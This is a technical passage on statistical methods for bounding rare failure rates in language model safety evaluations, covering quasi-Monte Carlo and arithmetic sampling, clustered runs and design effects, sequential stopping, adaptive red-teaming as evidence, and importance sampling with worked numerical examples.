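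### Using the dependence between points

The 11.3% limit allows for the possibility that all 1,000 runs in a replicate fail together. If we can rule that out, we can get a much lower limit.

Suppose a replicate has one random point in each of n equal cells, and the points are independent of one another. If the failure region fills a fraction pᵢ of cell i, the probability of no failures is the product of the factors 1 − pᵢ. The average of the pᵢ is p, and a product of non-negative numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The probability is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, its value for n independent points drawn uniformly from the whole space. This is a form of negative dependence, so the binomial bound for zero failures remains valid whatever the shape of the failure region.

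With one input, Owen's original scramble places points in this way. The random linear scramble has the same variance, but Jain and colleagues note that its points are not independent within their cells. For example, the region where the 11th binary digit is 0 has p = 1/2. With 1,024 points, row 11 of the scrambling matrix is zero with probability 1/1,024, and all the points then have the same 11th digit. Overall, the probability that every point misses the region is 1/2,048, compared with 2^(−1,024) for independent draws. The binomial argument therefore doesn't apply to linear scrambles in general.

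The gain coefficient, Γ, can replace it. Let u be the probability that a replicate contains at least one failure, and K the number of failures in it. For any non-negative count, u is at least the square of the mean of K divided by the mean of K². The mean of K is np and its variance is at most Γnp, so

u ≥ np/(Γ + np), which gives p ≤ Γu / (n(1 − u)).

Because replicates are independent, the number that contain a failure follows a binomial distribution, so the evaluator can calculate the exact upper bound on u. Putting that bound into this formula gives a valid confidence bound on p for any failure region, if Γ, or a limit on it, is known for the point set. The table gives the results for 25 replicates of 1,000 points at 95% confidence.

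| What we know about each replicate | Bound with no failures (per 10,000) | Bound with one failure in each of two replicates (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs are independent | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| No two points can fail together | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Γ is at most 1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Γ is at most e, as for scrambled Faure points | 3.5 | 8.2 |

In the best case, where no two points can fail together, RQMC lowers the bound for zero failures by only about 6% compared with independent runs. With Sobol' points and many inputs, Γ could be as large as n, and the bound would then be 12.7%, no better than the bound that uses only the limits 0 and 1. The method also needs replicates small enough that some contain no failures. If all 25 contain at least one, the upper bound on u is 1 and the formula gives no limit on p.

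## Writing a language model evaluation in RQMC form

All the RQMC results so far assume that a run is a function of a point in a unit cube and the evaluator chooses the points. We can write a language model's runs in this form, but the model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the cube needs about one dimension for each token.

### From random numbers to a run

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one token. The program can do this with one uniform number u by laying the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and taking the token whose interval contains u. If "yes" has probability 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2, then u = 0.62 gives "no". Another uniform number picks the prompt from the evaluator's list in the same way. A run of up to T tokens is therefore a function of T + 1 uniform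 numbers, and a grader turns the result into a 0 or a 1. If the grader is also random, it needs additional uniform numbers.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in much the same way, as a function of the prompt, one noise value per token and the grader's noise. The paper reports that giving two models the same noise can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them by up to 75%. Sharing noise makes the estimated difference between two scores more precise, but not the estimate of either score alone. RQMC would instead coordinate the noise across many runs of one model.

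An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 1,001 numbers. An agent that calls a model 50 times and receives 500 tokens each time needs about 25,000. The evaluator can't set the randomness in an agent's live web search or a person's reply, so those parts of a run remain ordinary independent sampling. An outside tester without access to the model's sampler can't choose any of the token numbers.

### Jumps in a thousand dimensions

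If u moves slightly past the edge of an interval, the token changes. This changes the probabilities of every later token, so the rest of the answer may be completely different. The failure indicator therefore has many jumps, but the fastest convergence rates for the median require an analytic function.

Even for an analytic function, 1,000 inputs would be too many. The leading factor in the error bound of Pan and Owen is 2^(−0.146d²/s), where d is log₂ n and s is the number of inputs. With s = 1,000 and about a million points (d = 20), the factor is 0.96, a reduction of only 4%. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of points divides the standard error of a single run by 1,024.

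With 1,000 inputs, the exponent that He gives for indicators, −1/2 − 1/(2s), is −0.5005, compared with −0.5 for Monte Carlo. Ignoring constants, RQMC with a million points would be more accurate than Monte Carlo by a factor of 1.007 when failures are common, and 1.002 when p is 1 in 10,000.

The points that lead to a particular completion form a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the box's volume is the completion's probability. A language model's failure region is a union of such boxes. If there are finitely many, its indicator function has finite Hardy–Krause variation, and the error eventually shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token completions, and with so many possible boxes, the faster rate may not appear at any practical n.

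### Low effective dimension

The best argument for trying RQMC anyway is that most of the 1,000 inputs may hardly matter. Pan and Owen make this precise by choosing a few inputs and averaging f over the rest. If the resulting function has nearly all the variance of f, then f is effectively low-dimensional, and the median may do well at realistic sample sizes. Sobol' points suit such functions because their quality parameter t for a group of k inputs grows no faster than k log s.

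In an evaluation, the most promising input is the one that picks the prompt. Suppose a small fraction a of prompts can cause a failure, and each of them does so with probability q, so that p = aq. Averaging over the tokens gives a function equal to q on those prompts and 0 on the rest. Its share of the total variance is

q(1 − a)/(1 − aq),

which is very close to q. If one prompt in 10,000 always causes a failure, the prompt accounts for all of the variance and the evaluation has an effective dimension of 1. If one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure a tenth of the time, p is the same, but the prompt accounts for only 10% of the variance. Removing that part completely would reduce the standard error by 5%.

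The first few tokens may also matter a lot, for instance if they determine whether the model refuses a request. Later tokens are less promising for RQMC. The number that picks token 40 may select a password after one opening and a harmless word after another, so its effect depends on the numbers before it. An agent may take the step that leads to failure at token 400 in one run and at token 4,000 in another. The failure rate then depends on thousands of inputs, even though each failure depends on only a few.

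Rarity can make combinations of inputs more important. Suppose a failure requires four independent events, each controlled by its own input and each with probability 1/10, so p is 1 in 10,000. Single inputs acting alone account for 0.4% of the variance, and the interaction of all four accounts for 66%. Only four inputs matter, but the points must be evenly spread in all four at once. Pan's guarantees for problems with many inputs don't cover this case, because they require the variation from such combinations to be small.

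An evaluator could measure how much of the variance is due to a chosen group of inputs by running the model in pairs that share those inputs and draw the rest independently. The variance due to that group is the probability that both runs in a pair fail, minus p². But when failures are rare, estimating this probability takes a very large number of pairs.

### One number for a whole completion

*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) avoids the high-dimensional cube by generating a whole completion from one uniform number, called a code. The method adapts arithmetic coding, a data compression technique.

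Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4, and the code is 0.7. The code falls in the interval for "No", which runs from 0.6 to 1, so "No" becomes the first token. The program then rescales the code to its position within that interval, (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.25, and uses 0.25 to pick the second token. If a comma follows "No" with probability 0.5 and comes first in the ordering, its interval runs from 0 to 0.5, so the program picks the comma. All completions that begin with "No," have codes between 0.6 and 0.8, and the length of that interval, 0.2, is the probability of that opening. The program repeats this step until the answer ends.

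Every completion has its own interval, and completions with the same opening have intervals next to each other. Vilnis and colleagues use evenly spaced codes and shift them all by the same random amount, which keeps averages over the completions unbiased. Different machines can generate the completions in parallel.

Their main aim was to get diverse outputs, but they also measured estimation error. Using a small translation model, they estimated the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, of the model's outputs for a given sentence. They repeated each estimate 100 times and averaged the standard deviations over 100 sentences. The average was always lower than with independent sampling, and about half as large once they used around 16 completions. Independent sampling would need about four times as many completions to match that.

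The improvement was clearest at low temperature, which concentrates probability on a few likely completions. Those completions have long intervals, so evenly spaced codes sample them in nearly the right proportions. A rare failure may instead consist of many unlikely completions with very short intervals.

### One interval or many

The benefit of a one-dimensional code depends on how the failures are arranged along it. Suppose p is 0.01 and the evaluator divides the code's range into 1,000 equal cells and draws one code independently at random from each. If the failures fill a single interval, that interval is ten cells long, and only the two cells at its ends can add randomness to the failure count. If the interval covers a fraction b of one end cell, it covers 1 − b of the other, so the variance of the count is 2b(1 − b), which is at most 1/2. The standard deviation of the estimated rate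 is therefore at most √0.5/1,000, or about 0.0007.

If failures fill 1% of every cell, each run fails with probability 0.01, whichever cell its code is in, and the standard deviation is 0.0031, the same as for Monte Carlo. The table gives the worst case when the 1% is split into several separate intervals of equal length.

| Failure intervals | Length of each, in cells | Largest standard deviation of the estimate |
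|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0031 |

Failures are likely to form a single interval when one opening leads to failure whatever follows, for example when the grader counts any answer that starts by agreeing to a harmful request as a failure. They are likely to be scattered when the outcome depends on a late token, such as one wrong command in a long agent run. Once an opening has a probability below 1/1,000, its interval is shorter than a cell, and the rest of the run is about as random as under independent sampling. If each token has a probability of about one half, this happens after ten tokens.

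We could treat the prompt as the first symbol of the code, so that a single number determines the whole run, but doing so uses up this evenness sooner. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, each prompt fills exactly one cell, so the evaluator runs every prompt once. This requires no special sampling method, and the tokens are as random as before. When there are many more prompts than runs, placing similar prompts next to each other could help by merging scattered failures into longer intervals. The order affects only the precision, provided the evaluator fixes it before drawing the codes.

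Better precision doesn't automatically give a tighter confidence bound. As we saw earlier, the binomial bound for zero failures remains valid with an independent code in each cell. A theorem Hoeffding proved in 1956 extends this to the 95% upper bound for higher counts. For ten failures in 1,000 runs, that bound is 1.7%, whether the failing codes fill one interval or many. If the evaluator knew that they filled one interval, ten failures in neighbouring cells would prove that p is between 0.8% and 1.2%. The positions of the observed failures may suggest such an interval, but they can't rule out small pockets of failure elsewhere.

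Evenly spaced codes with a common shift are riskier. If the first 1% of every cell led to failure, all 1,000 runs would fail together 1% of the time and none would fail otherwise. The estimated failure rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, roughly 32 times the Monte Carlo value. This pattern is unlikely in a language model, but the binomial bound is not guaranteed to hold unless the evaluator can rule it out.

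### Later work and the search for an application

Most later work uses these codes to get better answers. Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, generated 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Compared with independent sampling, arithmetic sampling raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 4.75 percentage points for one model and 3.25 for another. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.05 points. They list the restriction to one dimension as a limitation, and suggest ordering the vocabulary by meaning instead of at random.

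*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of coordinating samples: evenly spaced codes with a common shift, one random code per cell, and Sobol' points with a separate dimension for each token. It measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. On number puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and pattern puzzles, evenly spaced codes matched the pass@k of independent sampling with 25% to 47% fewer attempts. Sobol' points also beat independent sampling but generally did worse than the one-dimensional codes. The paper attributes their weaker results to spreading the points at each token position instead of over whole sequences.

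If one attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k can't exceed kp, by the same argument that bounded the chance of a failure in a replicate. Evenly spaced codes often came close to this limit. The same method could help an evaluator who wants to find at least one failure. A set of 10,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of including one if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A set of 10,000 runs with evenly spaced codes would always include one if the failures filled a single interval. Under that assumption, 25,000 evenly spaced runs without a failure would prove that the failure rate is below 0.4 in 10,000, whereas the binomial bound is 1.2 in 10,000.

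The puzzles may suit this assumption unusually well. A Sudoku normally has one solution, so the correct completion fills one interval, but a model can leak a password in many wordings. Li and colleagues chose tasks with compact symbolic answers partly to avoid this problem. Their models had 0.8 or 2 billion parameters, and the pass@k tests allowed at most 280 tokens per answer. They consider long reasoning an open problem because it would require spreading samples over meanings instead of wordings.

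They also show that taking every second code from an evenly spaced set gives a valid evenly spaced set of half the size. This lets them estimate pass@k for several values of k from the same runs. An evaluator could not use these subsets as replicates for median-of-means, however, because they share a random shift and so are not independent.

Four searches of preprints posted since 2025, on quasi-random and correlated sampling of language models, found no study that estimated an AI failure rate with the median of RQMC replicates. The searches did not cover the wider web or the news. *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a related method, pairing each random input to an image generator with its negative to get tighter confidence intervals for averages over the outputs. Such pairs would hardly help with a rare failure, because two points are too few to reduce the variance noticeably.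 *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) states that antithetic pairs usually bring little improvement for indicators in general.

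## Correlated runs in real AI evaluations

The points within an RQMC replicate depend on one another by design, while different replicates are independent. Ordinary AI evaluations also contain dependent runs, but nobody designed that dependence or knows its exact form, and it usually makes estimates less accurate.

Correlation between runs can arise in several ways. Evaluators often draw many samples from each prompt, and a prompt that causes one failure is likely to cause more. They may also write dozens of prompts from one template. Runs can share a tool, such as a search engine that returns the same malicious page every time, or an automated grader that keeps misjudging the same kind of answer. Agents that work in a shared folder can copy one another's mistakes, in which case the whole team is one cluster.

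### The design effect

Suppose each cluster has m runs, a single run has variance σ², and any two runs in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum over one cluster then has variance mσ² from the individual runs and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Compared with m independent runs, the variance is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. A cluster never gives more precision than 1/ρ independent runs, however large m is.

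An evaluator can also estimate the standard error without calculating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up the differences between its scores and the overall average. If the scores in a cluster tend to be too high or too low together, this sum is large; if they vary independently, the differences mostly cancel. With N scores in total, the standard error is approximately

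(1/N) √(Σ (sum of differences in cluster c)²), summed over all clusters c.

Miller calculated this for Anthropic models on three standard tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so an evaluator who ignored the grouping by passage would report an interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Later papers measured similar effects in other evaluations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from either 10 or 100 templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each rule. *Who Gets Named* (2026) sampled 20 responses per prompt and found that its 2,400 responses were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

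| Source | What a cluster shares | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, RACE-H | A reading passage | 1.1 times |
| Qiu, 40 coding tasks from 2 repositories | A software repository | 1.25 times |
| Miller, MGSM | One question in several languages | 1.9 times |
| *Who Gets Named* | A prompt | 2.4 times |
| Miller, DROP | A reading passage | 3.1 times |
| Qiu, 100 problems from 10 templates | A template | 3.5 times |
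| *DiagnosticIQ* | A maintenance rule | 6 times |

Repeated grading can be even less informative. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one AI grader gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one test set. None of these corrections detects an error that affects every cluster equally. If a grader misses a fifth of all failures, the estimated failure rate is a fifth too low, however many runs there are.

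### When there are few clusters

In the mathematics experiment, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score in 99% of draws with 100 templates but only 51% with 10, although the intervals were equally wide. Resampling whole templates from the observed data raised the coverage with 10 templates to 85%. On coding tasks, the same kind of method had only 53% coverage with two repositories. With one repository it had zero coverage, because resampling a single repository always produces the same data.

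Qiu avoids this problem by estimating ρ from other evaluation results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For average success rates, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. This method worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, where coverage with 10 templates was only 76%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated clustered tests with 3 to 100 questions. Neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage. The only method that did was a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success probability and treats the spread of those probabilities as unknown. The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to zero.

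When failures are rare, an evaluator may be unable to estimate the correlation between runs from the data. If no run fails, every score equals the average, so the clustered standard error is zero. A Bayesian model still gives an interval, but its width depends heavily on the prior assumptions about clusters.

### 500 prompts with 50 samples each

Suppose the evaluator gets the 25,000 runs in our example by drawing 500 prompts and running each one 50 times. One prompt in 1,000 is bad, and a bad prompt causes a failure 10% of the time. The failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, so the expected number of failures is still 2.5.

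But those failures come in bunches. A bad prompt causes about five failures in 50 samples, and there is a 61% chance that the 500 prompts include no bad one. The chance of an evaluation without failures is therefore

[0.999 + 0.001 × 0.9⁵⁰]⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

compared with 0.08 for independent runs. More samples per prompt would hardly help. The standard error is 1.54 in 10,000 with 50 samples and 1.41 in 10,000 with infinitely many, because the remaining error comes from the choice of prompts.

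The binomial bound after 25,000 clean runs is 1.2 in 10,000. That happens to be above the true rate here, but the method no longer has its 95% guarantee. If two prompts in 1,000 were bad, the failure rate would be 2 in 10,000, and the binomial bound would be too low in about 38% of evaluations.

To get a bound that holds for any pattern of failures, we can treat each prompt as one trial, as we did earlier with replicates, and count it as failed if any of its 50 samples fails. The failure rate p can't exceed the probability that a prompt fails in this sense. If none of 500 prompts fails, the exact 95% upper bound on that probability, and therefore on p, is 0.6%. This is 50 times the bound for independent runs, but we can't improve it without further assumptions, because a bad prompt might fail every time.

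The evaluator could use the same 25,000 runs differently. The table gives the standard error and the bound per 10,000, assuming the same bad prompts throughout.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Design effect | Standard error | Chance of no failures | Bound for any pattern if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 8% | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 13% | 6.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 61% | 60 |
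| 50 | 500 | 51 | 4.5 | 95% | 582 |

If new prompts take no effort to obtain, one sample per prompt is best. Otherwise, five samples from each of 5,000 prompts give almost the same standard error as one sample from each of 25,000, but the bound that allows for any correlation between samples from the same prompt is five times as high.

Knowing ρ would lower the bound, but the bound would still depend on how failure probabilities vary between prompts. In the example ρ is 0.1, because bad prompts fail 10% of the time and the rest never do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a beta-binomial model, in which failure probabilities vary smoothly from prompt to prompt. With ρ = 0.1 and no failures in the 500 prompts, this model gives an upper bound of 3.5 in 10,000. If we instead assume that every bad prompt fails exactly 10% of the time, the bound is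 6.0 in 10,000. Replacing the gain coefficient Γ with the design effect in the earlier formula for RQMC replicates gives a bound of 7.1 in 10,000, which covers every pattern with a design effect of at most 5.9. No theorem limits the design effect for a language model's prompts, so the limit has to come from other data or from a guess.

### Which prompts the estimate describes

The bound of 1.2 in 10,000 from 25,000 clean runs is valid for the average failure rate on the 500 prompts that the evaluator used. Once those prompts are fixed, the samples are independent, and for a given average failure rate, the chance of no failures is largest when all the prompts have the same rate. The wider bound is necessary only for a claim about other prompts of the same kind.

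NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", the score over the wider population of similar questions. It warns that evaluators often don't specify which one they are estimating. The report it introduces recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. These models can give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

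Kaur describes a published result that leaves unclear whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another.

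Official guidance is still general. NIST released a draft on automated testing in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by the end of March. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalize beyond what a benchmark covers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends diverse test items so that quirks shared by many items are less likely to affect the result. It does not cover how to interpret results or how to test a model's propensity to behave in certain ways. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, so estimates of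 failure rates fall outside the Network's guide.

Software for the basic corrections already exists. The Python library *evalci* (2026), for example, clusters repeated samples of the same item.

### Keeping clusters in one block

Median-of-means requires independent blocks, so the evaluator must decide how to divide the clusters among them. Blocks that share prompts are not independent, because a prompt that often produces failures raises the estimated failure rate in all of them. This would happen if each of 25 blocks got two samples from each of the 500 prompts, even though every block would have 1,000 runs.

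Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is bad and fails every time, so p is again 1 in 10,000. The 500 prompts have a 4.9% chance of including a bad one. If they do, every block contains at least two failures, and the median is at least 20 in 10,000. An evaluator who treats the runs as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 3.2 in 10,000 for a block average. The lemma of Devroye and colleagues would then imply that the median is within 12.6 in 10,000 of p, except with probability 3 in 100 million. But the error is at least 19 in 10,000 in nearly one evaluation in 20. Adding more blocks with the same prompts would not help.

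The proof works again if the evaluator assigns all 50 samples of a prompt to the same block, with 20 prompts per block. If prompts share templates, all prompts from a template must go in the same block. In the original example, with bad prompts that fail 10% of the time, the design effect raises the standard deviation of a block average to 7.7 in 10,000. For 25 blocks, the radius in Lugosi and Mendelson's theorem grows from 6.3 to 15.4 in 10,000. Even if the evaluator knew that the design effect was at most 5.9, a median of zero would give an upper bound on p of 2.3%. Counting clean prompts gives a tighter upper bound of 0.6% without that knowledge.

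If all the runs depend on one search engine or one grader, the evaluator cannot get independent blocks by dividing the data. They would have to repeat the test with separate tools.

### Corrupted blocks and real failures

Lecué and Lerasle developed the median's tolerance for faulty blocks into a general theory of robust learning. In their theory, some of the data are informative and the rest are outliers that may take any value. Each outlier can corrupt at most one block. If 12 of 25 blocks are corrupt, the median still lies between the lowest and highest averages of the 13 sound blocks.

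The guarantee weakens before that point. Suppose each uncorrupted block's estimate misses p by more than the radius with probability at most 1/4. If no blocks are corrupt, the median misses only when at least 13 of the 25 blocks miss, and the probability of that is at most about 0.3%. If five blocks are corrupt and all miss on the same side, only eight of the other 20 have to miss, and that bound rises to about 10%.

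As we saw earlier, the median filters out rare real failures as readily as faulty data. When failures come from a few bad prompts, this can happen even at a much higher failure rate. Suppose 3% of prompts fail every time and the others never fail, so the overall failure rate is 3%. An evaluation that runs 500 prompts 50 times each would include about 15 bad prompts and 750 failures. But if the prompts are divided into 25 blocks of 20, each block has a 54% chance of containing no bad prompt. The median of the blocks is then zero in about two-thirds of evaluations.

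### Stopping early

The binomial bound assumes that the evaluator chooses the number of runs in advance. Suppose independent runs fail at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator recalculates the 95% bound after every run, planning to announce a rate below 1 in 10,000 as soon as the bound allows it. The bound would allow this after about 30,000 runs with no failures, 47,000 with at most one, or 63,000 with at most two. Each of these outcomes has a probability of only 5%, but the chance of a false announcement within 100,000 runs is about 12%, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps adding runs.

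Confidence sequences solve this problem. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, and the probability that all of the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore use the data so far to decide when to stop. The betting method described earlier produces such sequences. Their intervals are usually wider than one computed for a fixed number of runs.

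Jain and colleagues explain that the betting method works without independent observations, as long as the expected value of the next observation, given all the earlier ones, is always the same. Repeated samples of a prompt violate this condition. In the example with 500 prompts, the first failure shows that the prompt is bad, and the expected failure rate of its next sample rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The evaluator can restore the condition by betting once on each prompt's average instead of on each run. If none of the 500 prompts produces a failure, even the largest possible stakes can then exclude only rates above 0.6%.

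*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a different approach to stopping, used by the UK's AI Security Institute. This Bayesian method keeps sampling test items where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and 10 repetitions, it removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials in nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when the measured rate is close to zero. However, precision under a Bayesian model does not guarantee coverage, and with few or no failures it can depend strongly on the model's assumptions.

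### Choosing prompts as results come in

Confidence sequences don't help if the evaluator uses the results to choose the next prompts. An evaluator who tries variations of every prompt that nearly caused a failure will find more failures than random sampling would. This search is useful for discovering problems, but the proportion of failures no longer estimates p. If the search finds no failures, the number of attempts is also misleading, because they were not independent draws from the intended distribution.

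Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last response, has completed one trial, not 100. A second trial would require starting again with a different tester and no shared information. One trial can still be strong evidence. If such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. To get equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 4,400 independent prompts without a failure. However, calculating the ninefold figure requires knowing how often the campaign succeeds against safe and unsafe models, which developers almost never report.

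Choosing test items adaptively can also save time when the goal is to predict an ordinary benchmark score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 language models' results on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to recover the full score. This works because models that do well on some items tend to do well on others, but a new model with an unusual failure might not follow that pattern. Without the statistical model, ten clean results from independently drawn prompts would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 26%.

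### Test prompts and real use

None of these corrections accounts for differences between the test prompts and real use. Kaur gives an extreme case in which failures occur only on prompts that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all real use. The test could then show no failures even though the model fails almost every time in real use.

Kaur compared real prompts with test prompts using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Prompts within two widely used safety benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.19, while their similarity to 9,089 real user queries was 0.055. Those queries came mainly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

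An evaluator can extend a bound to real use only by assuming something about how the two distributions differ. Suppose that, apart from a fraction ε of real use, no kind of prompt is more than M times as common in use as in the test. Then

failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate in the test + ε.

If the test gives an upper bound of 1.2 in 10,000, M is 10 and ε is 1%, the bound for real use is 1.12%. More test runs can reduce the first term, which contributes 0.12%. To reduce the remaining 1%, the evaluator has to identify the missing prompts and add them to the test.

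## Importance weights and severity scores, where heavy tails do arise

If an evaluator can calculate exactly how much more common each run is in real use than in the test, they can test under a distribution where failures are common and then correct the results. This method, importance sampling, can estimate very small failure rates from few runs. But it replaces the zeros and ones with weights that may be extremely uneven, and median-of-means was designed for such data.

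### Weights and their variance

Let P(y) be the probability that the model produces run y, and Q(y) the probability of that run under another distribution, called the proposal. The evaluator draws N runs from the proposal, gives each the weight w = P(y)/Q(y), and averages w·f, where f is 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that is 200 times as likely under the proposal as under the model counts as 1/200 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model can.

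The variance of one weighted result is the average of w²f under the proposal, minus p². *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposal with the smallest variance. When f is an indicator of failure, this proposal produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as the model. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer, but constructing the proposal requires already knowing p.

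For a realistic proposal that fails with probability r, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write the variance of the estimate as

(p²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. It is zero if the proposal multiplies the probability of every failure by the same factor. In that case, if r = 10%, about 900 draws give a standard error of 10% of p, however small p is. Plain sampling needs a million runs for that accuracy when p is 1 in 10,000.

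Uniform amplification is hard with a language model because the weight of a run is a product of one ratio per token. If the model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the proposal uses 0.6 and 0.4, each token multiplies the average squared weight by 1.042. The average squared weight is about 59 after 100 tokens and about 5 × 10¹⁷ after 1,000.

The variance can also be infinite. Suppose a failing run can last any number of steps, and after each step it continues with probability 1/2 under the model but 1/4 under the proposal. Each extra step doubles the weight and makes the run a quarter as likely under the proposal. The average weight is finite, but every possible length adds the same amount to the average squared weight, which is therefore infinite. Median-of-means still works, with error shrinking slightly more slowly than N^(−1/2), because all moments below the second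 are finite.

### A failure mode that the proposal nearly misses

Suppose a model leaks a password in 1 of 10,000 runs, and half of the leaks are in plain text and half are encoded. The evaluator built the proposal from examples of plain-text leaks, so 10% of its draws are plain-text leaks, each with a weight of 0.0005, but only 1 in 100,000 is an encoded leak, with a weight of 5. The estimate is unbiased, since 0.1 × 0.0005 and 0.00001 × 5 add up to 1 in 10,000.

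The evaluator divides 25,000 draws into 25 blocks of 1,000. A block contains about 100 plain-text leaks, so its average is usually between 0.4 and 0.6 in 10,000. Encoded leaks are too rare to appear in 13 or more of the 25 blocks, so the median doesn't reflect them.

| Encoded leaks in 25,000 draws | Chance | Average of all draws (per 10,000) | Median of 25 blocks (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
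| 0 | 77.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 19.5% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 2.6% | 4.5 or more | 0.5 |

The median is almost always between 0.46 and 0.54 in 10,000, so it looks precise although it is half the true rate. The median-of-means theorem still holds, but its radius is 10 in 10,000, ten times the true rate, because a single weighted draw has a standard deviation of 0.0158. With plain sampling, the standard deviation would be only 0.01, so this proposal is worse.

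The evaluator cannot see this in most samples, because they contain no encoded leaks, which account for 99.99% of the variance. The standard deviation estimated from such a sample is about 0.00015, a hundredth of the true value. If the evaluator uses this estimate in the theorem, the radius shrinks to 0.09 in 10,000, and the interval excludes the true rate.

The effective sample size ratio, a common check on importance weights, does not catch the problem either. It is (Σw)²/Σw² divided by the number of weights. If only plain-text leaks appear in the sample, the observed failures all have the same weight, so the ratio calculated over them is 1. The true value for this proposal is about 1/2,500. Yang and colleagues warn that failure modes absent from the sample can make χ² arbitrarily large while the observed ratio stays high.

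*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a large error of this kind. The researchers used two proposal-based methods to sample stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the samples to estimate how often the score was at least 3. The reference rate was 2.9 in 10,000, but the reused samples gave averages of 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000. The proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories and drew too few milder ones.

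### When taking a median helps

Bounding the weights also bounds the variance, as the median-of-means theorem requires, because the average of w²f under the proposal equals p times the average weight of the failures that the model itself would produce.

To limit the weights, the program can draw each run from the original model with probability α and from the proposal otherwise. Every run is then at least α times as likely as it is under the model, so no weight exceeds 1/α and the variance of a draw is at most p/α. With α = 1/2, the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling, even if the proposal misses a failure mode completely. In the password example, mixing reduces the standard deviation from 0.0158 to 0.0091.

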